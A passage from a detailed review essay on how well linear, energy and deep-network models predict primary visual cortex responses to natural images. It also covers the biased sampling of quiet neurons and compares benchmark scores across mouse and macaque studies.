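Yang Dan's laboratory found a similar shortfall in cats by a different method. The average of the images that precede spikes is no use for complex cells, so Jon Touryan, Dan and colleagues computed the covariance of those images, which records how pairs of pixels vary together. They then looked for patterns along which the images varied unusually. For most complex cells they found two, both resembling simple-cell receptive fields and differing in phase by about a quarter of a cycle, as the energy model requires. The method is designed to find the kind of squared terms that the energy model contains, which makes this agreement less impressive. However, artificial neural networks trained on complex cells' responses produced similar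 patterns with fewer such assumptions built in.

Using the two patterns, Touryan and colleagues could predict a complex cell's preferred orientation to within about 4 degrees on average. When they predicted the responses of the same kind of cell to natural images, the correlations were consistently better than those from a single linear receptive field, but for most cells they were still far below the ceiling set by noise. A model can therefore predict a neuron's tuning closely and still predict its responses to natural scenes poorly. A tuning curve shows how the response changes as one property of a simple pattern varies, whereas many properties vary at once in a natural scene. Natural scenes also engage mechanisms that a model with two filters leaves out, such as adaptation to contrast and suppression from the surroundings.

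Olshausen's later slides compare a V1 cell's response to 30 seconds of natural images, counted in 35-millisecond bins, with the response predicted from its receptive field. The correlation is 0.362, so the prediction explains about 13 percent of the variance. Without a noise ceiling for the cell, it is hard to tell how much of the rest a better model could explain, and we can't infer the average from a single cell chosen for a lecture.

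### Do linear models catch the gist?

The eight scientists who wrote the 2005 review disagreed about what such scores meant. David Tolhurst, a physiologist at Cambridge, thought the linear receptive field predicted responses better than its critics acknowledged. His evidence came from work he did with Darragh Smyth and colleagues on simple cells in anaesthetised ferrets. They flashed each of 500 photographs ten times, for a tenth of a second each time, and compared the cells' responses with the predictions of a purely linear receptive field.

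For the cell that Tolhurst presented, the correlation was 0.73. The photograph that excited it most contained a light-dark border at the place and angle that the receptive field predicted. The border had the opposite polarity to the receptive field, and the cell fired when the photograph disappeared, as expected. Tolhurst concluded that the linear model is broadly correct, and that nonlinear mechanisms might shrink responses without changing which features trigger the cell.

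Tolhurst acknowledged that this was the best-predicted cell in the study, and even its squared correlation is only 53 percent. The scoring also raised the correlation. Smyth and colleagues counted spikes during a photograph as positive responses and spikes after its removal as negative ones, so predicting the correct sign counted towards the score. If predictions and responses both followed a bell curve around zero, a model that predicted every sign correctly but gave no information about the size of the responses would have a correlation of 2/π, or 0.64. A correlation of 0.73 is therefore good evidence for Tolhurst's claim about the polarity and rough position of the trigger feature, but much weaker evidence that the model can predict how strongly the cell will respond.

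David, Vinje and Gallant had found that natural timing altered receptive fields the most. The experiment also avoided this difficulty, because a photograph flashed for 100 milliseconds contains no natural sequence of events. Carandini and colleagues likewise caution in their conclusions that this fairly successful attempt involved only static images. Tolhurst could therefore be right about flashed photographs even if Olshausen is right about films.

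### Should experimenters use natural scenes at all?

The same year, Nicole Rust, another author of the review, wrote an essay with Anthony Movshon called *In praise of artifice*, which defended simple stimuli. They accepted that a model of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but objected to using such scenes as the main tool for discovering the model.

The review gives a historical precedent for their side. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve cell generates its impulse by holding the voltage across its membrane at fixed values, a highly artificial condition. They would probably not have arrived at their equations if they had injected currents that imitated natural input. Similarly, an experimenter can use gratings to isolate one mechanism at a time and keep the films for the final test.

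Valerio Mante had done this in the LGN, the relay between eye and cortex. He used gratings to measure how LGN neurons adjust their gain and speed to brightness and contrast. He then kept those measurements fixed and predicted responses to film from a camera on a cat's head and to scenes from Disney's *Tarzan*, fitting only two parameters, the spontaneous and maximum firing rates. The model with adjustable gain predicted the responses more accurately than a fixed linear receptive field that also had two free parameters. Mante had not tuned the gain and speed adjustments to the films, so the improvement is good evidence that the grating measurements captured something about natural viewing.

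Gratings can also be informative about V1. *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex* describes 89 neurons tested with flashed natural scenes. Some responded to fewer than 5 percent of the images, while half responded to more than 25 percent. The neurons' responses to moving gratings accounted for 67 percent of the variance in this selectivity. That is a good result for artificial stimuli, but knowing how selective a neuron is does not tell an experimenter which images it will respond to.

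However, V1 receptive fields measured with gratings have been found to transfer imperfectly to natural films. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a grating-based receptive field unchanged. But the receptive field's shape would also be expected to depend on the stimulus if the model lacked some mechanism that the stimulus engages, such as gain control. Once the films have shown that something is missing, experiments with gratings might be the quickest way to identify it. Proponents of the two approaches disagree less about the evidence than about which experiments to do first. The case for starting with natural scenes is stronger further along the visual pathway, where the experimenter may not know which simple stimuli to try.

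### The events that the models missed

In the review by Carandini and colleagues, Olshausen answered the more hopeful authors by pointing to the kind of errors the models made. In the LGN, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing during a film, and its errors are mostly in their height. In V1, the models often predicted too small a response, but they also missed many events and predicted others that never happened. Olshausen took this as a sign that small repairs would not be enough.

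The arithmetic supports part of the argument. Suppose that gain control multiplies the output of a linear-nonlinear model by a factor g that changes over time:

r(t) = g(t) · f(K·I(t))

Adjusting g can correct a response that is too large or too small, but if f(K·I) is zero when the neuron fires, no value of g will produce the missing response. Correcting that error requires another filter, a different threshold or an additional source of input.

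The missed events do not establish Olshausen's further suggestion that the nonlinearity belongs to the whole network, so that describing one neuron would require recording others at the same time. In the four-pixel example, a simple-cell model fitted to the energy-model cell would miss its response to the shifted stripes entirely, and adding one filter would fix this. Gallant's models already allowed for insensitivity to phase, so the lack of that particular filter cannot fully explain the events they missed. But Rust and colleagues had found that some complex cells in monkeys need several more excitatory filters, as well as suppressive ones. Olshausen also did not report how many events were missed, so it is difficult to judge how much of the lost variance they represent.

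Eight years later, Köster and Olshausen ran a better test of the argument. In 103 cells from their cat recordings, they compared three models: a linear receptive field, a model based on Fourier power that ignores phase, and a flexible classifier. The classifier compares each 200-millisecond stretch of film with earlier stretches and predicts a spike if the new stretch resembles those that preceded spikes. It can therefore learn many kinds of nonlinear response without an experimenter having to specify the filters.

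Köster and Olshausen scored the models by the probability that a randomly chosen moment with a spike would receive a higher prediction than one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier beat the linear model in 94 of the 103 cells, but for most cells all the models stayed close to 0.5. The Fourier model did much worse than the other two. In the cells where the Fourier model beat the linear model, the classifier usually did much better than both, and they inferred that insensitivity to phase was not the main nonlinearity in those cells.

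For one of the better-predicted cells, the classifier explained 51 percent of the variance in the average response, not far short of the 63 percent that the repeats could explain. Yet it failed to reproduce many of the cell's sharp, brief peaks of firing. A model can evidently get a good conventional score when it captures the slow rise and fall of the response but misses the most abrupt firing.

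These results make it unlikely that a different curve on the output of a single linear filter would have made the predictions accurate. They are less decisive about the standard model as a whole, because Köster and Olshausen reduced the film around each receptive field to a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and left out gain control and the influence of the surroundings, which they list as a weakness. Carandini and colleagues wrote in 2005 that apparently nobody had yet built a V1 model with many of the known dynamic nonlinearities and tested it on complex films, and this experiment did not do so either.

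## Were most of the neurons never sampled?

Every V1 model is scored on neurons that an experimenter found and kept. Olshausen estimated that such neurons make up about 40 percent of V1, mainly because he supposed that at least half of V1 neurons fire too rarely for anyone to notice them. The argument for so many quiet neurons began with the brain's energy supply.

### What the energy supply allows

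Spikes are expensive. Ions rush through the membrane of the firing cell and of the cells it excites, and pumping them back uses up ATP, the cells' chemical fuel. If the cortex can spend energy P on spikes, has N neurons and pays E for each spike and its after-effects, the average firing rate is

r = P / (N·E)

The human brain's energy supply has little room to grow, since the brain already takes about 20 percent of the oxygen a person breathes in. *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* uses the term "quiet brain" hypothesis for the idea that the brain has only enough energy for occasional spikes from a small subset of its neurons.

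David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget in 2001. The version in Olshausen's slides assumes an average of 4 spikes per second and shows how signalling costs divide up at that rate. Peter Lennie's 2003 budget was tighter, allowing fewer than 1 percent of neurons to be substantially active at once. If 1 percent fire at 50 to 100 spikes per second and the others are silent, the average across all neurons is 0.5 to 1 spike per second.

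The budget limits the neurons' average activity, but not how that activity is distributed among them. If the same 1 percent of neurons were always the active ones, no experimenter could ever find the others by their spikes. Alternatively, every neuron could be active 1 percent of the time, and an experimenter with enough time and the right stimuli could find them all.

### How a threshold distorts the sample

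Overlooking quiet cells also makes the cortex seem more active than it is. Olshausen assumed that firing rates follow an exponential distribution, which has the same shape above any threshold. If the mean rate is μ and experimenters notice only cells with rates above a threshold θ, those cells exceed θ by μ on average, so their mean rate is θ + μ. If μ and θ are both 1 spike per second, experimenters notice e^(−1), or 37 percent, of the neurons and conclude that the cortex is twice as active as it is.

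The share of neurons lost depends heavily on the threshold, the firing rate below which experimenters pass over a cell. If the mean firing rate is 1 spike per second, losing the supposed 50 to 60 percent means passing over cells that fire as often as 42 to 55 times a minute. Someone advancing an electrode in search of a more active cell might well do that. But experimenters who kept every cell that fired at least six times a minute would lose only 10 percent. The slides plot the loss for a range of thresholds but do not measure which one experimenters use.

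The exponential shape is also doubtful. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from awake rats by pressing a glass pipette against one cell at a time. The pipette forms its seal whether or not the cell fires, so the method does not favour active cells. Firing rates followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, and a typical sound drove only about 5 percent of the cells to a high rate. The review *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (2022) argues for the gamma family, which includes the exponential as a special case. The table compares three distributions, each with a mean of 1 spike per second.

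| Distribution of rates | Seen at threshold 1 | Mean rate of those seen | Seen at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 37% | 2.0 | 90% |
| Gamma, shape ½ | 32% | 2.5 | 75% |
| Lognormal, median ⅓ | 23% | 3.4 | 79% |

The gamma and lognormal examples contain more very quiet cells, so a strict threshold misses more of the population and overestimates its activity by more. Even the lenient threshold misses a fifth to a quarter of the neurons in these examples.

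### The cells near an electrode

*Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015) describes a more direct sign that recordings miss neurons. Paired recordings in the rat hippocampus showed that an electrode can detect a neuron's spikes from up to 50 micrometres away. About a hundred neurons should lie within that distance, but experimenters usually report fewer than ten. Some researchers inferred that over 90 percent of cortical neurons are silent and called them the "dark matter" of neuroscience. If silence explained the whole shortfall, Olshausen's 40 percent would be at least four times too high.

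Silence probably doesn't explain all the missing neurons. Inserting an electrode damages tissue, and the body of a probe can shield it from nearby cells, so some of the missing neurons may be dead or firing undetected. Spike-sorting software, which assigns each recorded spike to a cell by its shape, misses others. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* points out that the software needs tens of spikes to recognise a cell. If it needs 30, a five-minute recording will miss cells that fire less than 0.1 times a second, while an hour-long recording will miss only those that fire less than about 0.008 times a second. Long recordings from implanted arrays should therefore recover many quiet cells, and Olshausen recommended such arrays as a remedy for biased sampling.

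Array recordings have not changed the older estimate of the share of V1 neurons that are orientation-tuned. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* cites single-electrode work for the figure that about 75 percent of neurons in the upper and middle layers of V1 are sharply tuned to orientation. The share in array recordings from the upper layers is consistent with this. Both counts would miss any neuron that stayed silent throughout, and neither shows whether an oriented line is a cell's best stimulus.

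### Thousands of patterns in macaque V1

Two-photon calcium imaging can answer that second question for many cells at once. Researchers use a virus to make neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell fires, and they watch the glow through a laser microscope. In *Complex Pattern Selectivity in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2018) imaged a patch of upper-layer V1 less than a millimetre across in each of two awake monkeys. They showed one monkey 9,500 patterns and the other 4,605. The patterns included bars, edges and gratings, but most were corners, curves, crosses and combinations of these.

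A cell counted as selective for complex patterns only if every bar, edge and grating evoked less than half of its strongest response. In one monkey, 44 percent of the analysed cells met this criterion, and in the other, 51 percent did. The curvature cells responded on average more than four times as strongly to their best curve as to their best bar or grating.

Part of that preference could be due to chance. The full set held 7,900 complex patterns and 1,600 simple ones, each shown only five or six times, and the highest of 7,900 noisy averages tends to exceed the highest of 1,600. But Tang and colleagues checked whether the strong responses recurred from trial to trial, and nearly all the curvature and corner cells passed this test. Noise is therefore unlikely to have created the preferences, though it may have exaggerated the ratios.

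The percentages also depend on which cells are counted. The researchers located cells by their responses, finding 1,142 in one monkey and 979 in the other, and then dropped the weakly responding ones, which left 767 and 816. If none of the dropped cells preferred complex patterns, the percentages would fall to 30 and 43. Even then, a standard test with bars would have described a large minority of each monkey's cells poorly.

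More than 70 percent of the complex-pattern cells were still significantly tuned to orientation. An experimenter who tested them only with bars would have taken them for ordinary orientation-tuned cells with modest responses. This explains how the arrays and single electrodes could agree on orientation while both missed the cells' stronger responses to complex patterns. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that many cells in macaque V1 without orientation tuning respond strongly to plaids, which are two gratings laid over each other. A test with single gratings could make such a cell look unresponsive.

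The conference abstract *A Large Dataset of Macaque V1 Responses to Natural Images* (2023) objects that artificial patterns bring their own bias. A cell that prefers a corner to a bar might prefer something else in a photograph. The study therefore recorded responses from 1,689 V1 neurons in three macaques to between 30,000 and 50,000 natural images.

### How rarely a V1 neuron responds

In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues showed 2,250 natural images to two monkeys while imaging 1,225 neurons in one and 982 in the other. A typical image drove only roughly 0.5 percent of the neurons above half of their own peak response, or about six neurons in one monkey and four in the other. Yet most of the neurons responded strongly to at least one image.

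The average neuron responded strongly to about 0.5 percent of the images, which matches the average share of neurons that responded strongly to an image. The two averages have to agree, although Tang and colleagues present the match as a finding. Each is the number of neuron-image pairs in which the response passed half the neuron's peak, divided by the number of possible pairs.

The figure does imply that a short search could easily miss such a cell. Suppose a neuron fires 40 times a second for 11 of the 2,250 images and is silent for the rest. Its average is 0.2 spikes per second, well below the threshold that Olshausen's estimate requires. An experimenter who showed it 50 random images would have a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one strong response. With 500 images, the chance would be 91 percent.

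Real neurons are rarely strongly active, but they aren't silent the rest of the time, and their weaker responses help identify what the animal saw. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey had seen. Using all the responses, it was right 54 percent of the time in one monkey and 38 percent in the other, where chance was 0.04 percent. The strongest 0.5 percent of responses were enough for about half of that accuracy, but reaching 99 percent of the full decoder's accuracy took the strongest 30 to 40 percent.

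The imaging also misses weak activity. In the decision letter published with the paper, the reviewers objected that the calcium sensor, GCaMP5, shows no detectable change below about 10 spikes per second. They called this an "iceberg effect" and warned that it could make the population look sparser than it is. Tang and colleagues replied that strong responses can exceed 150 spikes per second, so half of a cell's peak usually lies far above that threshold. This is a good defence of the 0.5 percent figure, which covers only strong responses, but it doesn't resolve the problem for the count of neurons, because a cell that never fires above 10 spikes per second would not appear in the data.

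### Surveys of the mouse

In mice, researchers have surveyed far more neurons with a fixed set of stimuli, so they did not have to choose cells that suited the stimulus. Saskia de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute imaged about 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex and published the results in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to the institute's summary, fewer than 10 percent behaved as the textbook models predict. About 60 percent responded reliably to something, but in more specialised ways than those models allow. The remaining neurons, roughly 30 percent, were active but did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment.

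The survey's 30 percent is well above the 5 to 10 percent that Olshausen allowed for unresponsive cells. But the survey pooled mouse V1 with other visual areas, and a cell that doesn't respond reliably to one set of films, photographs and gratings may respond to another. The figure is a poor substitute for a count in monkey or cat V1, though it suggests that Olshausen's allowance was too small.

The institute followed this with a survey of spikes, *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy* (Siegle, Jia and colleagues, 2021). It used up to six Neuropixels probes in each awake mouse, which are thin silicon shafts that record from hundreds of cells at once. The recordings yielded about 100,000 units, a unit being a set of spikes that the sorting software assigns to one neuron. Across six cortical and two thalamic visual areas, 60 percent of units had a significant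 receptive field on the screen, compared with 1.4 percent in the hippocampus, which served as a control. The other 40 percent of visual-area units may still respond to visual stimuli. Their receptive fields may have been beyond the edge of the monitor, or they may not respond to the small striped patches used for the mapping.

Probes and imaging give different results even in the same areas. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in awake mice under matched conditions. A larger share of neurons responded in the probe recordings, while the neurons in the imaging data looked more selective. Both differences would be expected if spike sorting drops quiet cells or merges several cells into one unit, and calcium sensors miss weak responses. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging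 and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measured spikes and fluorescence in matched populations, and also found that selectivity and decoding results changed with the method. Some of the sparseness in Tang's data therefore probably comes from the sensor, and some of the responsiveness in probe data probably comes from spike sorting.

Denser probes detect cells that older electrodes missed. *More than expected*, a 2024 study of the monkey LGN, reports units whose spikes deflect the voltage upwards. Experimenters who set their equipment to detect downward spikes would have missed them. But the study also lists biases that are still difficult to avoid in extracellular recording, towards cells with large spikes, high firing rates and visual responses.

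### Badly described or rarely driven?

A neuron can be missing from the 40 percent because experimenters never noticed it or because they tested it with the wrong stimuli. Tang's complex-pattern cells show that these causes overlap. One curvature cell was nearly silent for everything except certain arcs, so an electrode search with bars would probably have missed it. Most of the others responded enough to bars to be included in a conventional sample, but they would have been described incorrectly. A richer set of stimuli would solve both problems, and the energy budget does not rule this out.

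This suggests that Olshausen's explanation is partly right. Many V1 neurons respond strongly only on rare occasions, and single electrodes were bound to pick up the more active ones more often. But the evidence fits better with different neurons responding at different times than with most neurons never firing. In the macaque patches, most of the cells that Tang and colleagues could see had these rare strong responses.

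The number of neurons the researchers could not see is unknown. Many cell bodies in upper V1 were so dim at rest that the researchers could find them only when they responded, not by their shape. A neuron that stayed dark for all 2,250 images is missing from both the total and the 0.5 percent, so the result cannot replace Olshausen's 40 percent. Replacing that figure would require marking every neuron in a patch regardless of its activity, recording from all of them long enough to catch rare spikes, and using a sensor that can detect a single spike.

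## How well can V1 responses to natural images be predicted now?

The other factor in Olshausen and Field's product is the share of variance that models explain in the neurons experimenters record. In 2005, models explained 30 to 40 percent of the explainable variance. Deep networks fitted to thousands of neurons at once have since raised typical scores to between about 35 and 60 percent. But most of these scores come from mice, and several exclude the neurons that are hardest to predict.

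### Inside a digital twin

A digital twin is a deep network that researchers fit to recorded neurons and then use to predict the neurons' responses to new images. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built one for mouse visual cortex. They trained its four parts together on the responses of awake mice to natural films.

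The perspective module corrects for eye movements. The mouse faces a monitor with its head fixed, but its eyes still move, so the same frame can fall on different parts of the retina. A small network converts the pupil's position in a camera image into angles of eye rotation. The module then traces rays from a model retina to the monitor to find which part of the frame each point on the retina faces. Another small network, the modulation module, condenses the mouse's running speed and pupil size into eight numbers that track its arousal.

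Both modules feed into the core, which holds most of the model's capacity. Its early layers are convolutional, meaning that each layer applies the same set of small filters at every position in its input. The filters also cover the recent past. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, and a recurrent stage combines the result with the arousal signal and its own previous state. At each moment the core produces 512 numbers, called features, for every location on a coarse map of the visual field.

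The readout turns these features into the response of a particular neuron. Each neuron has a position p on the map and a list w of 512 feature weights. If h(p) is the list of features at that position, the predicted response is

r = exp(w·h(p) + b)

where b is a constant that sets the neuron's baseline. This is a linear-nonlinear model with learned features in place of pixels. Only 515 numbers belong to any one neuron: 512 weights, two coordinates and the baseline.

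Training adjusts all four parts to minimise the sum of r − y·log r over neurons and moments, where r is the predicted response and y is the recorded one. This error measure suits Poisson spike counts, and accuracy was 9.6 percent lower when Wang and colleagues used squared error instead. Removing the eye correction lowered accuracy by 2.3 percent, and removing the arousal signal by 2.8 percent. Arousal may matter more on single trials, because the researchers scored the model on averages over repeats, which cancel much of its effect.

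### Why the neurons share a core

A single neuron provides too little data to train a large network from scratch. Suppose a model needs 16 filters with 1,000 pixel weights each, and a recording contains 1,000 neurons. Fitting each neuron separately takes about 16,000 weights per neuron. If all the neurons share the same 16 filters, the model needs 16,000 filter weights in total plus 16 readout weights for each neuron, or an average of 32 weights per neuron. Convolution helps further because neurons that prefer the same feature at different places in the visual field all provide data for fitting the same filter.

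Antolík, Hofer and colleagues (2016), in *Model Constrained by Visual Hierarchy Improves Prediction of Neural Responses*, showed the benefit with a much smaller model. They imaged 260 neurons in three patches of mouse V1 while showing the mice 1,260 to 1,800 photographs. In their model, all the neurons in a patch receive input from the same nine simulated LGN cells through a shared layer of at most 20 or so units. The average correlation between its predictions and the neurons' averaged responses to new photographs was 0.47. When they fitted the same model to each neuron separately, the correlation fell to 0.30, about the same as the 0.29 of a linear-nonlinear model.

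Wang and colleagues extended the sharing across animals by training a core on more than 900 minutes of responses to film from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the other three parts of the model to each of four new mice. The median normalized correlation exceeded 0.65 in all four mice with less than 30 minutes of film, whereas models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than 60 minutes. A core trained on some mice can evidently supply most of the features needed to describe neurons in others.

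*Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* trained a separate network for each of 2,455 mouse V1 neurons instead of sharing one across neurons. On the same cells, these networks predicted responses better than linear models and the model of Antolík and colleagues. Experimenters can also collect more data from each neuron. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* followed about 300 neurons in each of two awake macaques for five days, recording responses to 34,000 images in one animal and 49,000 in the other.

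### Scores in macaques

The most often quoted macaque result comes from *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2017). The study used existing recordings from anaesthetised macaques that had seen 270 natural photographs, each flashed 20 times for a tenth of a second each time. A convolutional network was trained on part of this set and tested on the rest. The paper reported that the network came within 10 percent of the noise limit for 54 of 355 neurons, or 15 percent. The limit is a correlation, and explained variance is the square of the correlation, so the network still misses nearly a fifth of the explainable variance in a neuron at 90 percent of its limit.

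That claim is absent from the journal version, *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019). The preprint gives an average correlation of 0.56 before any correction for noise. The journal version gives 0.556 after the correction and 0.493 before it, for the same number of neurons. The journal version's correlations are therefore lower, although 0.56 and 0.556 look like the same result.

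The correction itself is probably too small for noisy neurons. To find a neuron's limit, Kindel and colleagues simulated new trials around its measured average responses and correlated the simulated averages with the measured ones. But the measured averages already contain noise, which this procedure treats as signal. With signal variance S and single-trial noise variance N, it gives a limit of about

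√[(S + N/20) / (S + 2N/20)]

when the correct limit is √[S / (S + N/20)]. For a clean neuron the two are almost equal. A neuron that ignored the images altogether would get a limit of 0.71 when it should get zero. Scores for unreliable neurons are therefore too low, and the count of neurons near their limit is, if anything, too cautious.

Kindel and colleagues got their best predictions with two convolutional layers and worse ones with one or three. In the preprint, they suspected that 270 images were too few to train a deeper network, so this result is weak evidence about how many stages of processing V1 needs.

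A core can be taken from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, or it can be trained on the recorded neurons. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) tested both approaches in macaques in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*. Kindel and colleagues also tested both, and found the same layer of the object-recognition network most predictive. In their data, however, the core trained on neurons did better than that layer, which Cadena and colleagues had not found. The two groups used different images and tuned their networks differently, and only Cadena and colleagues' monkeys were awake, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

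### Competitions and recent scores in mice

The Sensorium competitions removed some of these obstacles by giving all entrants the same recordings and keeping the test responses secret. The 2022 competition used greyscale photographs and recordings from seven mice, with 7,334 to 8,372 V1 neurons per mouse. The organisers showed each test photograph ten times.

*Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* (Deng, Schwendeman and Guan, 2024) describes the model that won the track in which models could use only the image. On the final test, it explained 56 percent of the explainable variance, and its average correlation with the averaged responses was 0.60. Judging by the reported gains, the organisers' baseline, also a deep network, explained about 44 percent. Much of the improvement came from averaging the predictions of several networks trained on different splits of the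 data. In the five mice whose responses were public, the winning model did better than the baseline for about 77 percent of neurons.

The 2023 competition switched to films. Its data covered 78,853 neurons in ten mice, with about 70 minutes of recording from each mouse, according to *Multi-Modal Latent Variables for Cross-Individual Primary Visual Cortex Modeling and Analysis* (2024).

*AVM* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score, 75 percent of explainable variance, for a network that keeps its core fixed and adds small adjustable modules for new animals or data sets. There is reason to doubt this figure. In a related test, the network scored 98 percent for one mouse, yet its correlation was only 0.66 with ten-trial averages and 0.46 with single trials. If it had captured 98 percent of the signal and still correlated at only 0.66 with the averages, the noise variance would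 be about 12.5 times the signal variance, and the correlation with single trials would be about 0.27 rather than the reported 0.46.

The two correlations imply about 49 percent for that mouse and, assuming ten repeats there too, about 45 percent for the headline result. These are rough estimates because the published correlations are averages over neurons. The mismatch may arise because the network also receives behavioural data. If the network uses these data to predict some of the trial-to-trial variation, its error falls, and the formula counts the improvement as explained signal. Neurons with almost no signal could also distort the average.

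*OmniMouse* (2026) trained models that can use images, behaviour and the activity of other neurons as input. Given one second of neural activity, such a model forecast the next second about as well as it did when given two full seconds of film. This doesn't measure how well responses can be predicted from the image. For the 2023 benchmark, *OmniMouse* therefore also trained a version on film and behaviour alone, the inputs that the other entrants used. The model tested on the 2022 benchmark was trained on the paper's largest collection of recordings, so any advantage there may come from more data as well as a better design.

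The table lists scores sorted by species and stimulus. Where a study reported a normalized correlation, the last column gives its square.

| Model | Species and stimulus | Neurons scored | Measure | Set | Explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear, from Antolík and colleagues | Mouse, photographs | 70 of 260, least noisy | Mean variance explained | A | 16% |
| Wavelet, same study | Same | Same | Same | A | 30% |
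| Shared hierarchical, same study | Same | Same | Same | A | 43% |
| Sensorium 2022 baseline | Mouse, photographs | One held-out mouse | Mean variance explained | B | 44% |
| Deng and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | B | 56% |
| Fine-tuned transformer, from Xu and colleagues | Mouse, photographs | 1,000 in ten mice | Mean variance explained | C | 67%, doubtful |
| Modular network, same study | Same | Same | Same | C | 75%, doubtful |
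| Trained from scratch, from Wang and colleagues | Mouse, films | One mouse, 14 recordings | Median correlation 0.48–0.65 | D | 23–42% |
| Shared core, same study | Same | Same | Median correlation 0.58–0.76 | D | 34–58% |
| Convolutional, from Kindel and colleagues | Anaesthetised macaque, photographs | All 355 | Mean correlation 0.556 | E | 31% |
| Same model | Same | Above 5 spikes per second | Mean correlation 0.69 | E | 48% |
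| Same model | Same | Below 5 spikes per second | Mean correlation 0.29 | E | 8% |

Only rows in the same set are directly comparable. In sets A to D, different models predict the responses of the same neurons, while in set E one model predicts the responses of different groups of neurons. Squaring the average correlations in set E somewhat understates the average variance explained, because the average of squared correlations is higher than the square of the average. Squaring the medians in set D doesn't cause this problem. The recordings in set D also include neurons from three visual areas next to V1, though Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between V1 and those areas in other mice.

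### How much deep networks add

On the 70 neurons of Antolík and colleagues, the shared model scored 43 percent, compared with 16 percent for a single linear filter. But a single filter is a poor approximation of the standard model, which can include several filters and divisive normalization. The wavelet model is closer because it combines many oriented filters and has linear and nonlinear parts. It scored 30 percent, 13 percentage points below the shared model. Adding normalization to the wavelet model might have narrowed this gap.

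Some comparisons with simple models are even less informative. In their preprint, Kindel and colleagues compared their convolutional network with a linear model whose average correlation with the responses was 0.008. Each image had 33 by 33 pixels, so the linear model needed 1,089 weights per neuron, and they had fewer than 200 photographs for fitting them. The linear model's failure therefore reflects the amount of data more than how nonlinear the neurons are. In the journal version, they ran a fairer test using linear models with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero, and the convolutional network still predicted the responses better.

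The 16-point difference between the Sensorium winner's 56 percent and the 40 percent that David and Gallant reported in 2005 is not a measure of progress, because the two figures were obtained under different conditions. David and Gallant used macaques, films and 14-millisecond bins, and extrapolated to unlimited fitting data. The competition used mice, still photographs and half a second of activity per image. Some of these differences favour the older figure and some the newer one.

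### What the best models still miss

The Sensorium winner left 44 percent of the explainable variance in its test mouse unexplained. The shared-core models left 42 to 66 percent unexplained in the median neuron in Wang and colleagues' recordings.

Part of the shortfall is due to limited data. Accuracy rose when Wang and colleagues increased the training film from 4 to 76 minutes, and they credit most of their improvement over earlier work to the size of their data set. Their architecture also helped, beating the previous best film model by 25 to 46 percent in normalized correlation on identical recordings. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap would close with unlimited recordings, so the unexplained half of a V1 neuron's response can't yet be taken as evidence of an unknown mechanism that accounts for all of it.

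A model's design can also limit how accurately it predicts responses. The digital twin predicts each neuron's response from the features at one small spot on the core's map. Other parts of the image can affect that prediction only if the core has already included information about them in those features.

### From natural films to other stimuli

A model could score well on natural films by learning regularities that hold only there. To test for this, Wang and colleagues trained a model on films alone and used it to predict responses to still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. Each of the four test mice had 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons.

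The shared core improved predictions for every stimulus type. For the drifting patches, models with a shared core reached a median normalized correlation above 0.55 after 16 minutes of film from the new mouse, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The models trained from scratch also needed more than an hour to pass 0.65 on new films in every mouse, so the two thresholds give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost in moving from films to patches. Squaring them gives 42 percent of the explainable variance for films and 30 percent for patches. Despite this loss, the models clearly learned more than the statistics of films.

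They were even better at reproducing tuning. Among the 11 percent of neurons with the strongest orientation tuning, the preferred orientation in the model differed from the measured one by a median of 4 degrees. With a looser threshold that included 43 percent of neurons, the median difference was 7 degrees. This check is useful but easy to pass, since the two-filter model of Touryan and colleagues did about as well on orientation and still predicted responses to natural images poorly.

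### Do selected neurons flatter the models?

Kindel and colleagues kept every neuron, so the effect of selection can be seen directly in their results. Their average was 0.556 overall, 0.69 for neurons firing above 5 spikes per second, and 0.29 for those firing more slowly. These averages imply that about a third of the neurons were in the slower group. Leaving out that group would have raised the share of explainable variance in the table from 31 to 48 percent without any change to the model. Keeping only neurons with an estimated limit above 0.80 had nearly the same effect, with an average of 0.68.

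The "neurons" in that data set also include small clusters of cells that the spike-sorting software could not separate. The score was 0.41 for the best-isolated single neurons and 0.64 for the rest. Kindel and colleagues attribute the difference to the clusters' higher firing rates. Their weak noise correction may have contributed, since it leaves noisy cells with lower scores. Either way, 0.556 overstates the score they measured for single neurons.

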